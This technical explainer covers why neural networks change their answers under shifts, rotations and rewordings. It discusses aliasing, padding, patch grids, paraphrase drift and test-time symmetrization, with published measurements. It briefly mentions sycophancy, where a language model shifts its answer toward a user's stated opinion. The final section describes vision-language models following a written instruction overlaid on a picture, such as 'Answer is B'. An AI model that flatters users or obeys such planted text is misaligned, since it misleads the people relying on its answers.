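# Symmetry failures in neural networks: why shifts, rotations and rewordings change a model's answer

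## What does it mean for a network to respect a symmetry?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a written question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. It is a stack of layers that each do fairly simple arithmetic, and training sets the numbers they use, called weights, by fitting them to examples. For many tasks, people know in advance that certain changes to the input should not change the output. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the camera moves slightly to the left, and a question about the capital of France has the same answer however it is phrased. Networks often change their output anyway. Shifting an image by one pixel can change an image classifier's label, and rewording a request can change a language model's answer.

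A symmetry of a task is a set of input changes that leave the correct answer unchanged, or change it in a known way. Identifying a symmetry requires knowledge of the task. For example, a picture of a coin still shows a coin after a half turn, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. A particular network may or may not respect the symmetries of its task.

### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that turns any input into another input, such as "rotate by a quarter turn" or "swap options A and C". If x is the input and g is the transformation, gx is the result. Transformations are easiest to reason about when they form a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the example of rotating a square by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.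 Two 90° turns make a 180° turn, a 270° turn undoes a 90° turn, and the 0° turn does nothing. The formal definition of a group includes these properties plus associativity, which means that the bracketing makes no difference in a chain of three transformations.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the transformations can produce. The Mona Lisa has an orbit of four pictures under quarter turns. Other orbits are much larger. A question with four answer options has 24 orderings, and a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) with 20 numbered nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ numberings.

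In a cyclic shift of an image, the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Cyclic shifts form a group, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. But when a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the frame on one side and new content enters on the other, as *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) points out. This is a realistic shift, and nobody can undo it from the shifted picture alone because the pixels that left the frame are missing. A theorem about cyclic shifts therefore does not automatically cover camera movements.

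### Invariance and equivariance

A network f is invariant to a group if, for every input x and every g in the group,

f(gx) = f(x).

A cat classifier should be invariant to shifts: the label "cat" should survive wherever the cat sits in the frame.

Now suppose the task is to draw an outline around the cat. If the cat moves ten pixels to the right, the outline should move ten pixels to the right as well, and an output that stayed put would be wrong. The property wanted here is equivariance, in which the output changes in a fixed, matching way:

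f(gx) = g′f(x).

The symbol g′ stands for the change in the output that corresponds to g. For the outline, g′ is the same ten-pixel shift, but it can also be quite different from g. If g reorders the options of a multiple-choice question so that "Paris" moves from B to D, the correct letter changes from B to D, and g′ is a relabelling of letters. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged.

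Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same two equations to language models, on problems well outside geometry. They treat sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answer towards an opinion the user has expressed, as a failure of invariance, because adding the user's opinion to the prompt should not change the answer.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is invariant to every transformation, but it is useless. The goal is a function whose output stays the same under the task's symmetries and remains sensitive to everything else.

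### How the parts of a network behave

Convolution is the basic operation of the convolutional neural network (CNN), for years the standard design for images. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the picture, and at each position the layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The same filter applies everywhere, so moving the input moves the map by the same amount. This makes convolution equivariant to shifts. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) makes this argument for an infinitely long signal and notes that the equivariance is imperfect at the borders of real inputs.

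Pooling replaces a region of the map with one number, such as its maximum or average, and global pooling does this for the whole map. A sum does not depend on the positions of its terms, so convolutions followed by global pooling give an invariant output. The same method works for other symmetries if equivariant layers are followed by a sum or a similar operation. In practice, problems start with stride, the step between the positions where a layer applies its filter. A stride of two skips every second position, which saves computation, but the argument for invariance then fails for most shifts because of aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its finest detail.

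The transformer, the design behind current language models and many vision models, starts from different parts. Its input is a sequence of tokens. In text a token is a word or a fragment of one, and in an image it usually stands for a patch, a small square tile of the picture. The central operation is attention, which *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics, presents as a weighted average. From each token the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and the output at position i is

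cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the weights αᵢⱼ sum to one over j and grow with the match between the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ. Nothing in this formula mentions where a token stands. If one shuffles the tokens, the outputs come out shuffled in the same way, a property that *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) states for image patches.

This is too much symmetry for language, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same three output vectors in a different order. Designers therefore add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Many language models also use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. As *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes, this restriction also adds position information, and the equivariance to shuffling disappears. The same mechanisms that let a model use word order also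 make it possible for the order of answer options to affect its answer, even though that order should not matter.

### Where the symmetry can come from

Engineers can build a symmetry into a network's architecture, as convolution does for shifts. The arithmetic then guarantees the symmetry for any weights, provided the proof's assumptions hold (for convolution, no borders and no stride).

Designers can instead leave the architecture alone and have the network learn the symmetry from transformed examples. They usually do this with data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly shifted, cropped or rotated copies of each picture, all with the same label. A closely related method for language models, consistency training, teaches the model to respond alike to prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter. These methods reward the network for satisfying f(gx) = f(x) on the examples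 included in training, but do not guarantee that the equation holds.

The remaining option is to impose the symmetry at inference, meaning when the finished network is in use. Symmetrization averages the network's outputs over transformed versions of the input:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), with the sum over all g in the group G,

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. To see why F is invariant, feed it hx, for some h in the group. The terms of the sum are now f(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh also runs through the group and meets each element exactly once, because h has an inverse. The sum has the same terms in another order, so F(hx) = F(x). This holds for any network f, however erratic. Note that the proof uses both defining features of a group, combining and undoing.

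Canonicalization is an alternative that takes less computation. It converts every version of an input to one standard version before the network sees it, for instance by sorting the answer options alphabetically. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) applies this idea to image transformations and makes any ordinary network provably invariant to them, since the network receives the same input for every version of an image. The difficult part is choosing the standard version, because the choice has to be the same whichever version comes in.

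An equivariant task needs an extra step to make the outputs comparable before averaging them. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, put 500 four-option science questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with public weights, and took a vote over 16 reorderings of the options for each question. When they translated each predicted letter back to the original order before voting, the vote was right 94.6% of the time, against 91.8% for a single pass in the original order. When they counted the raw letters instead, treating an equivariant answer as an invariant one, accuracy fell to 24.4%, which is chance level.

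### Full and partial invariance

The range of inputs on which a learned symmetry holds depends on the training data. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. Their example is a classifier that uses only the image's power spectrum, which records the strength of each spatial frequency and discards where things are. A partially invariant system does this only for patterns that appeared in training or resemble ones that did. Their example is a support vector machine trained on shifted copies. This older kind of classifier decides by comparing an input with stored training examples. It handles shifts of the patterns it has stored but is not guaranteed to handle shifts of others.

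Azulay and Weiss prove that a CNN with a stride of one throughout and global pooling at the end is fully invariant in this sense, even for patterns unlike anything in its training set. Augmentation alone gives no reason to expect more than partial invariance. A partially invariant network can still score well on ordinary test photographs because they resemble the training photographs, so the difference is easier to see on unusual inputs. The difference also matters for certificates, which are proofs that a prediction cannot change within a stated set of input changes. Full invariance to that set provides such a proof for every input, while partial invariance does not.

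### Two ways to count failures

Most networks in use are neither perfectly invariant nor hopeless, so one needs a number. Fix a set of allowed transformations, say all shifts by one pixel, and write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Consistency is the share of inputs whose prediction survives a randomly chosen transformation:

consistency = average over x and g of 1[f(gx) = f(x)].

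Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the network answers correctly under every transformation in the set, including the one that changes nothing. With y for the correct answer,

worst-case accuracy = average over x of min over g of 1[f(gx) = y].

Worst-case accuracy uses the most damaging transformation instead of a random one, and it requires the answer to be correct, while consistency only requires it to stay the same. The program that always answers "cat" has 100% consistency but very low worst-case accuracy.

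A model can look much less reliable under the worst shift than under a random one. Suppose each of nine shifts has an independent 3% chance of flipping a prediction. Consistency is 97%, but the chance that a prediction survives all nine shifts is 0.97⁹, or about 76%, so about 24% of images have at least one shift that flips the prediction. This figure assumes independence. It would be 3% if the same images flipped under every shift, and 27% if no image flipped more than once.

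Real networks fall between these extremes. Shifman and Weiss measured both consistency and an intermediate quantity, adversarial robustness, which is the share of images whose label stays the same (right or wrong) under every allowed shift. For realistic one-pixel shifts, ResNet-50, a standard CNN, had a consistency of 94.5% and an adversarial robustness of 86.5%. DINOv2, a large vision transformer, had 97.6% and 93.5%. If each shift changed labels independently, two or three shifts would produce gaps of about this size, but an image can move by one pixel in at least four directions. The label changes therefore seem to cluster in a minority of vulnerable images. Larger shifts widen the gap. At nine pixels, ResNet-50 had a consistency of 91.6% and a robustness of 69.8%.

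Worst-case accuracy is lower than the share of images with stable labels, because an image counts only if its label is both stable and correct. ResNet-50 labelled 76.7% of the unshifted images correctly. Its worst-case accuracy would be about 63% if the 13.5% of images whose labels can change under a one-pixel shift were all among these, and 76.7% if they were all images it already got wrong. The published averages are not enough to determine where in that range it lies.

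### Why a paraphrase is not a rotation

All of this assumes that we can say exactly which inputs belong to an orbit. We can for some changes to text, such as reordering answer options, renumbering the nodes of a graph or renaming the variables in a program, but not for rewording a sentence.

The first obstacle is defining a paraphrase. In strict logical terms, a paraphrase must have exactly the same meaning as the original, but linguists accept approximate equivalence, which is hard to define, as Bhagat and Hovy (2013) observe in *What Is a Paraphrase?*. They list 25 kinds of change that produce what they call quasi-paraphrases, and had two annotators judge samples of each. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions and 70% of changes that replace an action with its possible future effect. Bhagat and Hovy's example of the second kind turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into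 "Google bought YouTube". A model that answers a question about ownership differently after that change has made no mistake. Whether two sentences are paraphrases can also depend on context. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives a pair that are paraphrases when "club" means a nightclub but may differ in meaning when it means a sports club.

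Some rewordings also cannot be reversed. The sentence about the purchase, for example, leaves out the talks. The problem arises even in formal mathematics, where meaning is exact. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) study Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of Lean's proof steps can turn the statement x > 1 into x > 0, and x > 1 cannot be recovered from the result. Olejniczak and colleagues therefore use categories instead of groups. Categories are structures whose arrows can be chained together but not always reversed. They count two statements as equivalent only when arrows run both ways between them, and ask that a theorem prover succeed equally often on both.

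The steps at least combine exactly in Lean, whereas in ordinary language small differences add up. Bhagat and Hovy list "slim", "slender" and "skinny" as substitutes for one another, but "skinny" is usually less complimentary. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate news articles into another language and back 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off on a bend. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine, and after fifty the bus was receiving compensation. Thai was the worst of the six languages they tried, and French did little damage. Repeated paraphrasing within one language may also do less damage. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most models' paraphrases became less similar to the original at the first step and then stayed about as similar.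 The drift in meaning has to be measured for each model and method, since no rule bounds it in advance. The proof that symmetrization gives exact invariance no longer applies, because combining two acceptable rewordings may produce an unacceptable one.

Tahmasebi and Weber measured this drift in meaning by having a language model reword descriptions of graphs and testing whether each rewording still described the same graph. For graphs with 12 nodes, 88% did, but for graphs with 24 nodes, only 67% did. If a network changes its answer after an exact relabelling, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. A paraphrase may have changed the meaning, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error, and any measured failure rate is only as reliable as the check on the rewordings.

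## Why can moving an image by one pixel change the answer?

The designers of the first convolutional networks expected convolution and pooling to make an object's position irrelevant. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described an ancestor of today's CNNs that alternates the two kinds of layer. In a convolution layer, all the cells in a sheet detect the same feature, such as a corner, each at a different position. In a pooling layer, each cell responds strongly if any cell in a small neighbourhood of the previous layer does, so it stays active when the feature moves a little. Fukushima simulated the network with a 16 by 16 input grid, showed it the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each at random positions, and reported that the response of the last layer was "not affected by the pattern's position at all".

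The neocognitron's cells also became sparser with depth. Its sheets shrank from 16 by 16 cells to a single cell, so the deeper layers registered features at only some of the positions where they could occur. This is subsampling, which modern CNNs do with strides greater than one. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) warned that one cannot "literally expect translation invariance" from convolution combined with subsampling. They studied the wavelet transform, which splits a signal into coarse and fine components and keeps only some samples of each. They took a signal whose transform had a single nonzero coefficient and shifted it by one sample, which spread its power over many coefficients in several components. The coefficients simply shift with the input only if the input moves by a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system.

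### A worked example

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Take windows of two values and a stride of two, and apply them to a repeating signal and to the same signal moved by one step:

- Original: (0,0) (1,1) (0,0) (1,1) becomes 0, 1, 0, 1.
- Moved by one step: (0,1) (1,0) (0,1) (1,0) becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

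Simply moving the signal raises the average of the output from 0.5 to 1, so a classifier that relies on this average receives a different number.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps to find which one causes the damage. The first step takes the maximum at every position, which turns the original signal into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This step is equivariant. The second step discards every other value. It keeps 0, 1, 0, 1 from the original signal, but it keeps the other half of the moved signal's values, which are all ones.

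Moving the signal by two steps gives the output 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original output moved by one place, so the average stays the same. Zhang found this pattern inside VGG, a CNN with five pooling layers, using cyclic shifts of images of 32 by 32 pixels. Equivariance was exact for every shift up to the first subsampling step. After that it was exact only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled the required multiple. By the last layer it reached 32 pixels, the full width of the image, so the architecture doesn't guarantee equivariance for any shift that changes the image. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of a larger network, InceptionResNetV2, at 60, which leaves an exact guarantee for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

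### When the total survives subsampling

The sampling theorem explains when subsampling destroys invariance. Any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies. According to the theorem, evenly spaced samples determine the signal completely if the sampling frequency is more than twice the highest frequency in it. With a stride of two, the samples therefore determine the signal if every wave in it is longer than four pixels. Shorter waves appear in the samples as longer ones, which is called aliasing.

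In the pooling example, the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1 has an average of 0.75 and contains a wave that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 from one position to the next. Sampling every second position picks out only the wave's low points or only its high points, so the wave becomes a constant that lowers the average to 0.5 or raises it to 1. Blurring the sequence first with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ removes the wave, and both sets of samples then average 0.75.

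Simoncelli and colleagues gave the name "shiftable" to representations that avoid the problem, and Azulay and Weiss carried the idea over to CNNs. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and let the network keep only the responses at the grid points xᵢ. The feature is shiftable if one can recover its response everywhere by interpolating between the grid points:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

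where B is a fixed interpolation curve. By the sampling theorem, such a curve exists if r contains no waves too fine for the grid.

Now suppose that the last layer of the network adds up the responses at the grid points, as global average pooling does apart from a constant factor. Azulay and Weiss prove in a few lines that this total is invariant. Adding up the interpolation formula over all positions x gives

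Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The inner sum has the same value K for every grid point because the curve B is the same everywhere and only its centre moves. When the image shifts, the full set of responses on the left shifts with it, so their total stays the same. The total over the grid points is this total divided by K, so it also stays the same, even though the individual samples may all change. The argument ignores the borders of the image, which cause separate problems. The proof also covers images in which different regions move by different amounts, provided that each feature and the part of the image that influences it stay within one region.

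Suppose a detector responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of two, it responds to an eye on an even-numbered pixel and misses one on an odd-numbered pixel, so its sharp response breaks the symmetry. A detector with a broader response picks up the eye in both cases. Its response may land on one grid point or be split between two, but the total can be the same.

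### Why blurring the image once is not enough

If a CNN consisted only of convolutions, blurring the input enough would prevent aliasing, because convolution cannot create frequencies that its input lacks. But a CNN also applies an activation function to each number after a convolution, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Clipping a smooth wave at zero gives it sharp corners, which contain arbitrarily high frequencies. As *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out, ReLU therefore causes some aliasing however fine the grid is. Squaring each number instead would at most double the highest frequency, so a grid twice as fine could represent the result without aliasing.

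Azulay and Weiss give a numerical example. They take a single spike, move it by one pixel, and blur both versions with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 for one version and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the other. Both add up to 8, so the blurring has worked. Next comes a ReLU with a threshold of 5, which subtracts 5 from each value and sets negative results to zero. The first version becomes all zeros, while the second keeps a 1. (Their table prints 6 instead of 1, but the totals differ either way.)

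Azulay and Weiss show that an activation late in the network can harm shiftability even if no further subsampling follows it. Whatever a network computes after subsampling, it could also compute on the full grid with suitably spread-out filters, and then subsample at the end. Any fine detail that the later activations would create on the full grid therefore makes the final features less shiftable, even if the network sampled a perfectly smooth signal. Whether the final features are shiftable depends on the learned weights, so blurring before each stride reduces the failures but does not rule them out.

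The same fault affects networks that produce images. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, noticed that fine detail such as texture seemed to stay at fixed pixel positions in generated pictures while the object it belonged to moved. They traced this to aliasing and changed the generator's signal processing, which made it equivariant to shifts, even by fractions of a pixel.

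### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss supplied the founding measurement of the problem in classifiers. They took six pretrained networks from Keras and PyTorch, two software libraries, and tested each on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. For each photograph they made two versions that differ by one pixel and look the same to a person. They did this in four ways:

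- They cut a random square out of the photograph, enlarged or shrank it to the size the network expects, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with a smooth continuation of the picture.
- They left the small photograph where it was on the black background and changed its size by one pixel.

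In the harshest of these tests, the label changed for nearly 30% of photographs. Crops, which resemble the networks' training images, changed the label less often. The published figures for five of the networks follow.

| Network | Label changes, crop | Label changes, black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
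| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The shift was a fixed one-pixel step, not one chosen to cause errors, so these rates are for ordinary small movements. The PyTorch figure for ResNet-50 on crops is close to the 5.5% that Shifman and Weiss later measured for realistic one-pixel shifts. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ by more than a factor of two on crops, so a network's general design does not by itself determine how stable it will be.

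The labels might change only when two categories were already nearly tied. To address this objection, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top category changed. The average change was between 2.7 and 5.8 percentage points for crops and between 3 and 9.3 for the black background. These averages include the many photographs whose label did not change, so some individual changes must be large. But in many of the photographs whose label did change, the top categories could still have been nearly tied.

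Two further experiments link the failures to subsampling. In the first, Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers in three of the networks. A one-pixel shift changed less than 5% of the answers when the classifiers used early layers, and the share rose with depth, as the theory predicts, because every stride and activation adds an opportunity for aliasing. In the second, they trained two small CNNs, one with subsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images. Both were right about 80% of the time, but only the network without subsampling was perfectly stable, even on image sizes not used in training.

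Leaving out subsampling takes a lot of computing resources when images are large. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, explain that the filters in later layers would have to grow to cover the same area of the image, which requires many more weights. The full-size maps can also exceed the memory of the processors used for training.

### Why training on shifted copies does not cure it

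The networks in these tests all learned from random crops, so each was as likely to see a picture as the same picture moved by one pixel. In principle, this training could have solved the problem by producing smooth filters that satisfy the sampling theorem. Azulay and Weiss argue that it produced only partial invariance, and over a narrow range, because the training pictures are composed alike. Photographers put their subject in the centre and fill the frame with it. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can do well on these by learning to ignore small shifts of large, central dogs.

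If this is right, stability should depend on how closely a picture resembles those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss first tested this by varying the size of the photograph on the background. At about 220 pixels, close to the standard input size for VGG16 and ResNet-50, a one-pixel change altered the label around 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, it altered the label around 30% of the time for the more modern networks. They then went back to ordinary crops and scored each picture by how similar its features were to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed almost 30% of the time for the least typical. All three networks tested showed this pattern.

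The second result is a correlation, and unusual pictures may be harder to classify, which would leave the network closer to a tie between answers. Azulay and Weiss did find that one network's confidence in a picture predicts how stable the other networks are on it, though apparently less well than similarity to the training set does. An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives more direct evidence because it varied the training pictures. Networks trained on shrunken pictures with a black background became more stable mainly on pictures of that kind, and those trained on enlarged crops mainly on enlarged crops, so neither group learned to tolerate shifts in general.

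Aliasing and biased training data are complementary explanations. Aliasing makes the network's internal features change when the image moves, and the network learns to ignore those changes only in images like those it was trained on.

### How image borders reveal position

Zero padding also breaks the symmetry of a CNN, as subsampling does. Near the edge of an image, a filter extends past the border, and most CNNs fill the gap with zeros. This keeps the output as large as the input, but it also lets the network detect the edge.

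*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) demonstrates this with a network that should be unable to tell positions apart. It has one convolutional layer with a single 5 by 5 filter, no stride, and global max-pooling. It has to tell whether a small picture is in the top left or the bottom right corner of a larger black image, and it succeeds every time. The filter's centre never leaves the image, so all five of its columns pass over a pixel in the interior, but only three pass over a pixel in the outermost column. A filter whose weight is concentrated in one of the other two columns will respond to an object anywhere except at that edge.

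Large networks trained for ordinary classification also encode position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two networks that had learned to classify ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to draw a map of horizontal position from their features. The correct map was the same for every image, so an image's content could not help the layer draw it. The correlation between the layer's map and the correct one was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, where 1 is perfect. When the layer worked from the raw image instead, the correlation was 0.01. The deepest of VGG16's five blocks held the most position information, and the first held the least. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38.

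Researchers disagree about whether a CNN needs padding to encode position. A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that it does, but a second experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert contradicts this. They trained networks to tell whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, one arrangement always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested the networks on new images with the same placement and on images with the placement swapped. With zero padding, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 8.4% when the placement was swapped, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks had mostly learned to use height instead of colour order. Without any padding, it fell from 100% to 0.2%. An unpadded filter stops at the edge of the image, so the outermost pixels meet even fewer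 of its weights than they do with zero padding. When Kayhan and van Gemert added enough padding for every pixel to meet every weight, accuracy was 89.7% on both sets. The underlying cause therefore seems to be that pixels near the border meet fewer of the filter's weights, as commonly happens with zero padding.

The border can influence the whole image, because each layer passes information further inwards. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, could still distinguish the two corner positions when a black margin of 128 pixels surrounded them, and no pixel in a standard 224 by 224 input is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Position was the task in that experiment, so it doesn't show how much position matters to an ordinary classifier. To measure that, Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNet-18 on part of ImageNet and compared its labels for two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels.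 The labels disagreed in 13.6% of cases with zero padding and in 11.6% with the fuller padding. Blurring before each subsampling step instead reduced the disagreement to 11.7%, and both changes together reduced it to 10.0%. In this network, borders and aliasing contributed about equally, and most of the disagreement remained after both changes.

Position information is sometimes useful. The sky is usually at the top of a photograph, for example. Islam, Jia and Bruce found that a VGG16 trained to label every pixel scored about half as well without zero padding, which gives the network cues about position. Whether a network should ignore position depends on the task and on whether the positional patterns in the training images will also hold in the images it is used on.

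### The patch grid in vision transformers

Vision transformers have little pooling, and often none, but they subsample heavily in their first step. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, cuts the image into patches on a fixed grid. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 becomes 196 tokens. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that turning patches into tokens this way is the same calculation as a convolution with a stride of 16. If the image moves one pixel to the right, every patch loses its rightmost column of pixels, gains a new column on the left, and holds the rest one pixel further right. The contents of the patches stay intact only if the image moves by a multiple of 16 pixels in each direction, which is true of one in 256 possible two-dimensional shifts.

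Even a shift of exactly 16 pixels can change the answer, because the same patches appear one place further along and receive different position encodings, so the rest of the network gets different inputs. Some later designs encode only the distance between tokens. According to Michaeli and Soudry, this restores equivariance for shifts by whole patches but does not help with smaller shifts, which still change the contents of the patches.

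Accounts of which other parts cause the failure differ, mainly because they consider different shifts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) attributes it to the patches and the position encodings, and counts the layers that process each token separately as equivariant. Michaeli and Soudry include some of those layers among the causes. The first account is correct for shifts by whole patches, because a layer that processes every token the same way gives the same output for a token wherever it is. But a one-pixel shift is a sixteenth of a patch, and for such fractional shifts the activation functions cause aliasing, as they do in a CNN. Some vision transformers also group their tokens into fixed windows or merge neighbouring tokens. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) shows that each of these steps also breaks the symmetry, so averaging all the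 tokens at the end does not produce invariance.

The grid still affects recent models. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on tasks that require an output for every pixel, such as marking which pixels belong to a road. Ercan ran each image through the model with the grid in four positions, realigned the outputs, and averaged them. On ADE20K, a standard set of scenes, this raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2 and from 48.8% to 49.6% for DINOv3.

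Averaging several predictions often helps in itself, so Ercan compared the method with other ways of averaging four shifted copies, using DINOv3 on street scenes. A single pass scored 52.9%, the best alternative scored 53.2%, and averaging over four evenly spaced grid positions scored 53.5%. The choice of grid position therefore matters, but its average effect on accuracy in this test was well under one percentage point. Ercan expected larger effects near object boundaries, where a patch is most likely to straddle two things. In a related test on street scenes, DINOv3 gained 1.0 points within five pixels of a boundary, only slightly more than the 0.8 points it gained across the whole image.

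## Do current vision models still fail when images are shifted or rotated?

The networks that Azulay and Weiss tested in 2018 were trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs. Later models are trained on far larger and more varied collections, and some researchers expected this to make them stable without a change in design. Gunasekar suggested in 2022 that with very large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself". Shifman and Weiss, who quote this view, tested it on DINOv2 and on OpenCLIP, a model trained to match two billion pictures with their captions.

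### What a one-pixel camera movement changes

Shifman and Weiss produced realistic shifts by resizing each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out a square of 224 by 224, and then moving the square by one pixel. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which no possible position of the square would cut off any of the main object.

Shifman and Weiss checked whether shifting a photograph changed the network's label or its representation, the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes before it assigns a label. Other systems often use this list directly, for example to search for similar pictures. The researchers used it to find each photograph's closest match among 1,300 other pictures from the same category, and checked whether the match stayed the same after a shift. The table gives the share of photographs for which the result held under every allowed shift.

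| Model | Same label, one pixel | Same neighbour, one pixel | Same neighbour, up to nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 46.3% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 65.6% | 29.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 57.0% | 22.2% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 62.4% | 26.9% |

DINOv2's two figures for a one-pixel shift differ so much because the nearest-neighbour test is far more sensitive than the label test. A label changes only if the representation crosses the boundary between two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and most photographs lie well inside one category. The nearest neighbour comes from 1,300 pictures of the same kind of thing, and several may be almost equally close. If the two closest are at distances of 1.00 and 1.01, a movement of just over 0.005 can swap them.

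A one-pixel shift gave 38% of photographs a new nearest neighbour, which shows that DINOv2's representation isn't invariant, but not how far it moved. Stable labels can hide this, because a label can stay the same when the representation changes. Someone who builds another system on the representation therefore can't assume that it will be as stable as DINOv2's ImageNet labels.

The probability a model assigns to a label can also change a lot. Shifman and Weiss plotted DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" as the square slid sideways across one photograph, and the probability changed sharply within a few pixels. For a picture of a black widow spider, the probability oscillated, and they attribute the oscillation to the patch grid.

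The comparison between models suggests that more data alone isn't enough. ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN trained only on ImageNet, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on both tests and clearly more stable than OpenCLIP. The models differ in design as well as data, so this isn't a controlled experiment. (Shifman and Weiss also took OpenCLIP's labels from its nearest neighbours instead of a trained classifier, so its label figure is not strictly comparable.) Size did help when the design and data stayed the same. ConvNeXt-L kept its neighbour on 65.6% of photographs, compared with 59.2% for a smaller ConvNeXt.

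### Questions about shifted pictures

Many current systems are vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Typically, a vision transformer turns the picture into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 pictures with short questions. They shifted each picture cyclically in eight ways, by up to 16 pixels to the left or right. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures and Gemini's for 17%. A typical single shift changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's.

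Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran nearly the same test on newer models with public weights. Their main results come from testing Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, so random variation in generated text did not affect the results.

| Change to the picture | Answers changed per trial | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
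|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift, up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping, up to 16 pixels per side | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Rotation by 30° either way | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Written instruction over the picture | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Any change in the full set | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The 37.6% covers the full set of changes, so it is not a failure rate for geometric changes alone. The set also includes rescaling and written instructions, such as "Answer is B", that name an option the model had not chosen. A model that follows such an instruction has a security problem rather than a symmetry problem. The share for geometric changes alone must lie between 17% and 38%.

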